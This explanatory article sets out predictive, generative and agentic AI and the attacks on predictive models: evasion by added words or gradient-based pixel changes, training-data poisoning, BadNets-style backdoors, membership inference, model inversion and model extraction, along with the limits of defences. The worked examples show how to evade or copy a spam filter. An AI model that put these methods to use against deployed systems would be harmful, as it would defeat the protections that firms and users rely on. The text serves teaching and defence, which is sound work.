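# Predictive, generative and agentic AI: how the three categories differ and why the difference matters for security

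## Background: models, systems and what an attacker wants

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in use today is software whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. It falls into three broad categories. Predictive AI takes an input and returns an estimate about it, such as a class, a score or a number. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, that resembles the data it learned from. Agentic AI repeatedly calls a language model (a generative model of text), carries out the actions the model selects, and feeds the results back to it.

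The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans its security guidance around these categories. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* has separate entries for predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents, and several agents working together. NIST describes predictive systems as forecasting future outcomes from historical data, but its examples include classification services and the screening of job applications, where the software mostly assesses something that already exists, so it is safer to read "predict" as "estimate". Newer NIST documents use different names for the same things. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI".

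The categories overlap. Most agents contain a generative model, and a generative model can do a predictive job, such as deciding whether a customer review is positive. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems, reported that predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications.

### Training and use

Each kind of system is built around a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The model computes *f*(*x*; θ), where *x* is the input and θ is the full set of parameters. A very simple spam filter might have one parameter per word, so that "urgent" raises a message's spam score and a colleague's name lowers it. Large language models have billions of parameters, and no one can tell what a single one is for just by looking at it.

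A training algorithm sets the model's parameters, θ, automatically. It runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. In supervised learning, the most common method for predictive models, each example has a label that gives the right answer, such as whether a message was spam. During deployment, when the model is in use, its parameters stay fixed while it receives new, unlabeled inputs.

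Developers train large generative models in stages. One developer first trains the model on an enormous general collection of text or images (pre-training), and then the same developer or another trains it further on a smaller, more specific set (fine-tuning). Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often handle data collection, training and application development, and that this is more common with generative AI than with predictive AI. A firm that buys a writing assistant may therefore depend on training data it has never seen, collected by a company it has no contract with.

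Training and use can overlap. Google's Gmail spam filter, for instance, kept updating on newly received mail, so a message it had filtered could later become a training example. In a draft outline of security measures for predictive systems, NIST (2026) counts maintenance as a third stage of a model's life, after training and deployment. One of the outline's two scenarios is a hiring tool that scores applicants' CVs and that the employer updates after interviews and hires. Anyone who applies supplies an input to the model and may also supply training data for its next version.

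### The model and the system around it

A model does very little on its own. Someone has to supply its inputs, decide what happens to its outputs, and provide a computer to run it on. The system is the model together with the software, data and permissions around it.

Official and academic texts are often unclear about the difference between an AI model and an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of them ambiguous about where a model ends and a system begins. Even NIST's classification of attacks uses "AI system", "AI technology" and "AI application" interchangeably.

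For neural networks, which underlie nearly all current generative AI, Sun and colleagues propose defining the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, the fixed plan by which the parameters combine with the input. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. European law makes a similar distinction. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems. On that basis, the European Commission considers that an AI agent will typically be an AI system containing a general-purpose model, though it acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different kinds of artefact.

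Two disputes show why the distinction between a model and the system built around it matters. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority banned OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, over the way OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The authority let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. As Sun and colleagues point out, this remedy changed the system, but the disputed data may already have affected the model. In a Chinese case over obscene output from an application called AlienChat, the court held the application's developers responsible, not the underlying model, because it found that components they had added at the system level elicited the material.

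The distinction between a model and the software around it also applies to security fixes. Retraining the model doesn't change which files the software can open. Tightening the software's permissions can restrict that access, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

### One email, three systems

Suppose an outside attacker sends a firm an email that looks like a supplier's note about an unpaid invoice. The attacker chose every word and expects software to read it before any person does. The email reaches all three of the firm's systems that process incoming mail.

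The first is a spam filter, a predictive system. It outputs one number, say 0.07, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the message is unwanted. The mail server then applies a fixed rule, comparing this number with a threshold that an administrator has chosen and delivering the message to either the inbox or the junk folder.

The second is a generative system, an assistant that summarises email. When an employee asks for a summary, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the language model gets for one output. Here the context consists of the product maker's instructions, the employee's request and the email. The model then writes a few sentences, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The employee reads the summary on a screen and decides whether to pay the invoice, ring the supplier or do nothing.

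The third is a mail agent. The employee has asked it to deal with the morning's correspondence and may well be in a meeting while it works. The software assembles a context much like the assistant's, but adds descriptions of tools, which are functions outside the model that the software can run. One tool opens files on the firm's shared drive, and another sends mail. The model still outputs only text, but when that text is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle may repeat a dozen times before anyone looks. The software acts with whatever permissions the firm has given it, and any message it sends goes out in the firm's name.

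The assistant and the agent could contain exactly the same model, parameter for parameter. Everything that separates them lies in the system.

### What an attacker wants

Computer security has long sorted attacks by what they break, and Vassilev and colleagues keep the three traditional headings for AI.

An availability breakdown is deliberate interference that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system. This can happen without a crash, for example when an attacker makes a filter so inaccurate that the firm switches it off.

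An integrity violation makes a system perform badly at its intended purpose and produce outputs that serve the attacker's purpose instead. Both parts of the definition matter because models also make many mistakes without an attacker. For example, researchers have altered images of stop signs so that a vision model classified them as speed limit signs. This is an integrity violation because the researchers chose the error.

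A privacy compromise leaks restricted information. The information may concern the training data, the model's parameters and architecture, or, with generative systems, material the system can access while it runs, such as a firm's internal documents. Older security texts use "confidentiality" where this field uses "privacy". The newer word can mislead, because under NIST's definition copying a company's secret model is a privacy compromise even if no individual's data is involved. Attackers often steal a model to prepare for further attacks, since knowing its parameters lets them plan much stronger attacks on its integrity.

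For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. The attacker can be the system's own user, and the victim may be someone else.

### What an attacker can do and know

A goal tells a defender little until it comes with an account of what the attacker is able to touch. Vassilev and colleagues list capabilities separately for predictive and generative systems, and the two lists largely coincide. Five entries cover most of what follows from them:

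- Control of training data. The attacker inserts or changes some of the examples from which the model learns. Developers who scrape the public web for data leave this open to anyone who can publish a page there.
- Control of the model. The attacker can change the parameters themselves, for instance by being the party that supplied the model.
- Control of inputs at the time of use. The attacker alters what a finished model receives. NIST's name for this is "testing data control", although the data in question is live.
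- Control of outside resources. The attacker can edit documents, web pages or other material that a generative system reads while it runs.
- Query access. The attacker can only send requests and look at the answers, as any customer can.

The list for predictive AI also includes control of the learning algorithm's source code, which an attacker might gain through a third-party library. It separates attackers who can choose the labels on poisoned examples (examples planted to corrupt training) from those who cannot.

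The sender of the hostile email has a different capability against each kind of system. The filter takes the email as its input, so the sender controls the input at the time of use. The assistant and the agent take their requests from the employee and read the email while carrying them out, so for them the email is an outside resource. The sender has no query access to either of them and will probably never see the summary, but may have query access to the filter. If anyone can open an account with the firm's mail provider, the sender can open one, send test messages to it and see which folder they land in. If the filter keeps learning from incoming mail, the sender also controls a small part of its training data.

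An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test how a defence holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the ordinary interface reveals, which makes these the most practical attacks against commercial products. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters, or has data similar to the training set.

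### The learned part and the computers it runs on

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of a model. An attacker who words a message so that a spam filter's model misjudges it is attacking the model in this way. The output is wrong even though every computer works as configured and every password is safe. An attacker who instead steals an administrator's password and adds his own address to the firm's list of approved senders also beats the filter, but he exploits nothing it learned, and the same method would work on a filter made of hand-written rules. Vassilev and colleagues classify only adversarial machine learning attacks and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity.

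When ordinary software has a security flaw, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and replace them, but a model's error may be spread over millions of parameters that work well on other inputs. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no proofs of comparable strength exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and some published results set limits on how well popular defences can ever work. Engineers therefore adopt most defences for the learned part of a system because they have held up in tests so far, and a new attack may defeat them.

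Detection also differs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that one concern at a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants was that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which covers the same workshop, adds that a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output or an unintended action.

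The two kinds of attack can occur together, most visibly when a firm downloads a model from someone else. The file may contain ordinary malicious code, which existing scanners have a fair chance of finding. It may also contain parameters that an attacker has trained so that the model misbehaves when it receives a particular signal. Vassilev and colleagues think that detecting such parameters requires new methods.

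AI systems still need ordinary security. In its draft outline for predictive systems, NIST assumes that an organisation already runs the agency's standard measures for systems of moderate importance, and adds AI-specific measures to those. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* summarises a separate draft on data centres, which covers who may enter them, how operators manage the machines, and where the data sits.

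An attacker can also use AI as a tool instead of targeting it. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile treats securing AI systems, defending with AI and resisting AI-enabled attacks as three separate areas of work, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. If the stranger used a chatbot to draft the invoice email, that falls under resisting AI-enabled attacks. How the filter, the assistant and the agent then handle the email falls under securing AI systems, whoever or whatever wrote it.

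## What predictive machine learning is and where it came from

The labelled examples that train a predictive model are pairs (*x*, *y*). For the firm's spam filter, *x* is a list of features computed from an email, and *y* is 1 for spam or 0 for legitimate mail. Training yields a function that takes a new *x* and estimates *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each possible *y* given that *x*. An output of 0.90 for spam means that about nine in ten emails with those features should be spam.

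The task is classification when *y* is one of a fixed set of categories, and regression when *y* is a number on a continuous scale, such as the days until a pump fails. A regression model usually returns one number, the average *y* to expect for that *x*.

The loss function determines what the model ends up estimating. For two classes, developers commonly use the log loss:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

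Here *p* is the model's estimate of the probability that *y* is 1. If the filter gives 0.90 to a message that is spam, the loss is 0.11. If the message is legitimate, the loss is 2.30, and it grows without limit as the estimate approaches 1. Averaged over many emails, this loss is lowest when *p* equals the true probability, so minimising it favours accurate probabilities as well as correct classifications. Squared error serves the same purpose in regression, where it is lowest on average when the model predicts the mean of *y*.

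A model with enough parameters can reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so developers test it on labelled examples they kept out of training. A good test result indicates how well the model will perform only on new inputs that resemble those examples. People who write emails to get past a filter deliberately make them different.

### A spam score worked by hand

A toy email filter might have four parameters, with values invented here for illustration. Every email starts with a score of −1.0, called the bias. The word "invoice" adds 1.2, a link to an unknown domain adds 2.0, and a known sender subtracts 2.5. An email from an unknown sender that contains both the word and the link therefore scores −1.0 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 2.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), turns any score *s* into a number between 0 and 1, so 2.2 becomes 0.90.

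| Email | Score | Estimated probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender, neither warning sign | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Unknown sender, "invoice" only | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Unknown sender, "invoice" and unknown link | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Known sender, "invoice" and unknown link | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Known sender, "invoice" only | −2.3 | 0.09 |

The score is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 2.2 means the odds that the message is spam are about 9 to 1. An unknown link multiplies those odds by about 7.4, and a known sender divides them by about 12. Statisticians call this model logistic regression, which is confusing because it is used for classification.

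Suppose the filter is still in training and the email that scored 0.90 is labeled "spam". The algorithm changes each parameter that contributed to the score by a small step size, say 0.1, times the error *y* − *p*. The error is 0.10, so the bias and the weights for the two warning signs each rise by 0.01. If the label were "legitimate", the error would be −0.90 and each would fall by 0.09, which would lower the estimate for that email to 0.87. This change is nine times as large because the estimate is nine times as far from the label. The algorithm repeats this process over the whole collection until the loss stops falling.

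The toy filter would give the hostile invoice email a probability of 0.90 if it came from an unknown sender and contained an unknown link. To lower that to 0.07, as in the earlier example, the attacker would have to change the email until its raw score was about −2.6. Changing an email in this way is called evasion.

### The estimate and the decision

The number 0.90 doesn't settle what happens to the email. The administrator's threshold is the decision rule, and where to set it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *a* be the cost of sending a legitimate message to the junk folder and *b* the cost of letting spam into the inbox. Junking a message with spam probability *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and delivering it has an expected cost of *pb*. Junking is cheaper when

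*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A firm that considers a lost message four times as bad as a piece of spam should set the threshold at 0.80, which sends the email that scored 0.90 to junk. Another firm could use the same model but consider a lost message nineteen times as bad, in which case it should set the threshold at 0.95 and the email would reach the inbox. An administrator can change the threshold in a minute without retraining the model, so anyone with access to that setting can disable the filter without altering the model.

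Sometimes a person makes the decision and uses the estimate only as advice. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions.

US federal rules depend on the same distinction. Agencies must label an AI use "high-impact" if its output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the most closely watched group, including machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, agencies justified the change by saying that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. That may be technically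 true and still understate a model's influence, since people may pay little attention to a threat that the model ranks last.

### From least squares to deep networks

People have fitted functions to data by minimising a loss for more than two centuries. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 to work out the orbits of comets from imperfect observations. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed how to combine several measurements into one score that best separates two groups, and in 1941 David Durand applied the technique to loan records to tell good borrowers from bad. Fair, Isaac and Company, founded in 1956, sold scorecards based on this technique. A scorecard gave points for an applicant's answers, and the lender added them up and compared the total with a cut-off. The toy spam filter has the same form. With credit scoring, lenders used a sum and a threshold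 in place of much of the loan officer's judgement.

With the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, machines began learning from one example at a time. The perceptron also added up weighted inputs, but it adjusted its weights whenever it got an example wrong. It could only separate classes that a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can separate. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described what this limit rules out. For example, no choice of weights lets such a model flag only the emails that contain exactly one of two warning signs. The toy filter has this limit too. Networks with several layers can overcome this limit, and in the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, a practical way to train them.

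Early spam filters relied largely on hand-written rules. In 1998 Mehran Sahami and colleagues trained a filter on labelled mail using naive Bayes, which compares how often each feature occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. They junked a message only if its estimated spam probability exceeded 99.9%. By the formula above, that threshold implies that losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as delivering a piece of spam. Spammers were also a new kind of opponent for predictive models. Loan applicants had always had reasons to distort the facts, but a spammer could send thousands of variants of a message and keep whichever got through.

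Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik presented the standard form of support vector machines in 1995. These models separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and they can draw curved boundaries with modest computation. They output which side of the boundary a case falls on and how far it is from the boundary, so a developer who wants a probability has to add a further step. Around 2000, Jerome Friedman developed gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It works very well on ordinary business data arranged in rows and columns. In the Bank of England's survey, it was by far the most common type of model, at 32% of uses.

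All these methods normally depended on people to choose the features, such as a link to an unknown domain. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled images, and it learned its own features from the pixels. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million parameters, so an auditor can't read it line by line and object to a particular line, as they can with a scorecard.

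### Two meanings of "predictive AI"

The people who built these systems called their work regression, pattern recognition or machine learning, and businesses often bought it as "predictive analytics". Somebody had surely used the term "predictive AI" before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the category was of little use until then because most commercial AI was predictive.

The work of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, shows the label taking hold. According to VentureBeat, he shared a set of slides called "AI Snake Oil" in 2019, arguing that much of what companies sold as AI did not and could not work. In the slides, he called the most doubtful group "predicting social outcomes". In a later interview with Raconteur, after ChatGPT's success, he sorted AI into perception, the automation of human judgement, and "predictive AI". In Princeton University's *AI hope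 versus hype*, a December 2023 interview, he explained how predictive AI differs from generative AI. He said that generative AI can speed up things people can already do, such as writing or drawing, whereas forecasting the future is hard for anyone, and AI isn't getting better at it.

Narayanan uses "predictive AI" in a narrow sense. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, defines the same category, under the name "predictive optimization", as systems that use machine learning to produce a decision rule, apply it to individuals, and base it on a forecast of a future outcome. Their example is COMPAS, which US courts use before trial to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wang and colleagues argue that such systems share flaws that better technology won't easily fix, and that people should treat each one as illegitimate until its developer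 shows how it avoids them.

NIST uses "predictive AI" in the wide sense, which covers any estimate. Half of Vassilev and colleagues' classification of attacks is about predictive AI, but their glossary has no entry for the term. Their examples include image classifiers, malware detectors and spam filters. Facial recognition also counts as predictive AI under this usage, whereas Narayanan classes it as perception, the group he considers most genuine.

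Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, buses and spacecraft. People there argue over whether vehicles harm the environment, while one side means bikes and the other means trucks. The term "predictive AI" now causes some of the same confusion because it covers both spam filters and COMPAS, and evidence for or against one doesn't settle whether the other should be used.

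Part of the narrower criticism, which applies beyond courts and hiring, is that an accurate estimate can lead to a bad decision. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in their book under the heading "A Good Prediction Is Not a Good Decision". For example, researchers in the 1990s trained models on hospital records to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the estimate to send those patients home would have removed the cause of their low death rate. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that many automated decision systems are designed as prediction problems. But when an organisation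 acts on a model's output, it changes the outcomes that the model learned from.

The wider meaning of "predictive" is more useful for security. An attacker trying to get past a CV screener faces the same kind of model as one trying to get malware past a detector, whether or not the model's output concerns the future.

### Where predictive models work now

In fraud detection, *x* describes a payment and *y* is whether it turned out to be fraudulent. In credit scoring, *y* is whether a borrower defaulted. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 57% of finance firms reported using AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk, including pilots.

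NIST's draft outline for predictive systems includes a maintenance example as well as a hiring tool. In the maintenance example, a model predicts equipment failures from sensor data, software issues the repair orders automatically, and the operator updates the model based on the repairs the equipment actually needed. Both cases have missing labels. If engineers replace a pump early, nobody learns whether it would have failed, and an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

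Malware detection is difficult partly because malicious files are rare. Vassilev and colleagues note that such security uses need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose a detector checks a million files a day and 100 are malicious. If it wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless files, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and analysts have to find the 100 real cases among them. Some organisations let the software respond automatically. Government Executive (2026) lists a behavioural anomaly detector "w/ Automated Enforcement" among the high-impact AI uses at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

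Vassilev and colleagues stated that predictive systems still made up most industrial AI in 2025, but they gave no figure, and the available surveys count different things. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots) accounted for 17% of AI uses. Most of the rest were probably predictive, although the survey also counted methods such as clustering, which groups data without labels.

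The Cambridge survey measured the share of firms using each kind of AI, while the Bank of England counted individual uses. In the Cambridge survey, 75% of finance firms were adopting classical machine learning in 2026, 71% generative AI and 52% agentic AI. Firms also reported using generative and agentic AI more widely than supervised learning alone. These results seem to conflict with the Bank of England's, but the two surveys are compatible if generative AI has reached nearly as many firms as the older methods but has fewer uses in each. For example, a bank with forty fraud and credit models and one chatbot would count once under each heading in the Cambridge figures, but the Bank of England would count forty predictive uses and one generative use. The Cambridge sample is also worldwide and includes more fintech companies than traditional institutions.

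US government figures show a rapid shift toward generative AI. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative uses increased ninefold. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies in 2025, but warns that agencies report their own figures and that some offices are unsure what to include. The claim that most deployed AI is predictive is therefore well supported for British finance in 2024, but much less so for all industries in 2026.

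## How predictive models are attacked

The toy spam filter gave the hostile invoice email a score of 2.2 and a spam probability of 0.90. Suppose the filter also gives "agenda", "minutes" and "rota" weights of −0.8 each because they appeared mostly in legitimate mail. The attacker adds a line containing all three words and leaves the payment request and link unchanged. The score drops to 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so a firm with a threshold of 0.5 delivers the message. Six words with that weight would lower the probability to 0.07.

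In this kind of attack, called evasion, the attacker needs to control only the input at the time of use. The firm's threshold affects how much the attacker must change that input, and at 0.80, adding two words is enough.

### From added words to altered pixels

An attacker can read off which words to add from the toy filter's weights. An image classifier has no such list, because its pixels pass through many layers, but an attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises for a small increase in that value. Backpropagation, the method that trains the network, also computes this gradient with little computation. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images.

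Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss, *y* is the correct label, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the best-known example, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the change, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). People can't see the difference between the two pictures.

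Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a linear model has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε*mn*. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 (a number invented for this example), changing each value by 0.007 shifts the score by about 10.5, over four times the shift from the three office words. Random noise of the same size does little, because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel.

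They tested this on logistic regression, the same kind of model as the toy filter. Its error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change that large is visible, but people still read the digits easily. For deep networks the linear account is only an approximation, and Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people don't perceive. The single step is also far from the best attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that its inventors designed it for speed and that taking many smaller steps gives better results.

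Evasion research started with spam. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek in 2005, showed how to find changes that get a message past a linear filter. In 2013 groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently used gradients to find such changes for more complex models, including deep image classifiers in Szegedy's case. Other researchers then carried out attacks with physical objects, including one team that printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition.

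Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. However, they had full knowledge of the classifier, and it only had to classify images already cropped to the sign. A car must first detect the sign, at changing distances and angles, which makes the attack harder.

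Attackers can also work without the gradient. Some methods estimate it from the confidence scores that a service returns, and others need only the final label. *Guessing Smart* (2018) used labels alone to attack Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image service. After 346 queries, the service labelled a picture of a person "bear", although the alteration was still visible. A third method is to train a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and send that input to the real target, since different models often make the same mistakes. Researchers used a substitute model to get past Proofpoint's commercial email protection.

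### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attack changes the model itself by altering its training data. The attacker must control some of that data, as a spammer does if a spam filter keeps learning from incoming mail.

Suppose the spammer sends obvious junk padded with "agenda", "minutes", "rota" and hundreds of similar words. Users correctly mark it as spam, and the filter trains on it. If the filter had given such a message a probability of 0.07, the error is 0.93, and with the earlier step size of 0.1 the weight of each of those words rises by 0.093. After enough messages, the filter treats ordinary office words as signs of spam and starts sending the firm's own correspondence to the junk folder. Blaine Nelson and colleagues tried this in 2008 on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, and made it useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages. In a narrower version, they chose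 words likely to appear in one particular future message, to keep that message from reaching the victim.

Broad poisoning of this kind is fairly easy to notice because accuracy falls for everyone. Nelson's group proposed testing each new training example and leaving it out if it reduced accuracy. Targeted poisoning, which changes the result for a few chosen inputs, is much harder to detect because it leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service and let antivirus products label it.

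To use a backdoor, an attacker usually needs to control both some of the training data and the later input. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues built the first one, BadNets, by adding a small mark to some training images and changing their labels. In one experiment, a detector of US street signs classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker was on it. The detector worked normally on signs without the sticker, so a customer who tested it on clean photographs would not have noticed the backdoor. When the researchers retrained the network for a different sign-recognition task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

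An attacker with access to the model may not need access to the training data. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send parameter changes to a central server, so one compromised device can send harmful changes. A model's supplier has even more direct access to the model.

Defenders look for backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger, or by training a second classifier to recognise tampered models. The first method generally assumes a fixed trigger, such as a patch in one position, but attackers have since used reflections, sunglasses and triggers that move. The second can require training thousands of models for comparison. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. This is discouraging for efforts to build a general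 detector.

### Getting information out of a model

Privacy attacks leave the model as it is, and the attacker often needs only query access.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples in particular, so the simplest method is to guess "member" whenever the loss on a record is below some cut-off. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues used a more elaborate method. They trained imitation models on similar data, so that they knew which records were in each training set, and then trained a classifier to tell a model's responses to its training records from its responses to new ones. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial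 services had built from 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google's and 74% for Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. An attack with high average accuracy can still wrongly label many records as members, so later researchers prefer to measure how many members an attack finds while making very few of these errors.

Reconstruction attacks aim to recover a model's training data. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a face recognition model by searching for the image that gave the highest score for a chosen name. The result was blurry, but the best crowd workers could use it to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. The method recovers a typical image of a class rather than a particular training photograph. It was so revealing here because each class was a single person. Later attacks have recovered actual training examples, but under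 demanding conditions, such as when the attacker has the model's parameters or knows every other record in the training set.

Model extraction copies the model. The toy filter shows how little this can take if a service returns probabilities. The natural logarithm of the odds turns each probability back into a score:

- An email with no relevant features gets 0.27, so the bias is about −1.0.
- Adding "invoice" gives 0.55, a score of 0.2, so that word's weight is about 1.2.
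- Adding an unknown link gives 0.90, a score of 2.2, so the link's weight is about 2.0.
- Sending the same email from a known sender gives 0.43, a score of −0.3, so that feature's weight is about −2.5.

An attacker can recover the four parameters of a simple model with four queries. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this method on commercial services, and copied one logistic regression model hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in about 70 seconds. Deep networks are harder to copy. Recovering an exact copy through queries is impossible in general, and even a copy that always gives the same answers can take too much computation to find, so attackers tend to settle for one that usually gives the same answers. A rough copy may be enough for the spammer, because it still shows which words lower the score.

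### How well the defences hold

The most successful defence against evasion is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. In the notation that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use, the developer looks for parameters that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

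The inner part finds the change δ, within a size limit, that raises the loss most for each example. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the average of those worst-case losses. When Goodfellow and colleagues first tried a simple version on handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model's average confidence on the images it still misclassified remained high, at 81.4%.

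Researchers have measured progress since then mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They let an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and measure the share of images the model still labels correctly, called robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models published from 2018 to 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best reached 75.28% and labeled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On unaltered images, the defended models scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On the larger ImageNet photographs, average robust accuracy was 46.69%, even though the attacker could change each value by only half as much.

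Sources differ on which CIFAR-10 model leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, but the disagreement makes little difference because that model reached only about 74% accuracy under attack. An attacker who follows the rules still beats the best defences on about a quarter of the images.

More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson's team predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the chips then in use. In a small study, the team found that people shown attacked images also levelled off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. Models are therefore closer to human performance than the benchmark suggests, though they remain roughly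 15 points behind.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, and other defences have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting attacked inputs, and Tramèr and others later broke thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each one. Randomised smoothing, which does give a guarantee, adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result.

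The guarantee covers only small changes. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images against changes with a length below 0.5. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Moving every value in a 224-pixel-square image by one brightness step gives a length of about 1.5, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a change like the one to the panda. Formal verification, which proves properties of a network by logic, also gives guarantees, but it's too slow for large networks.

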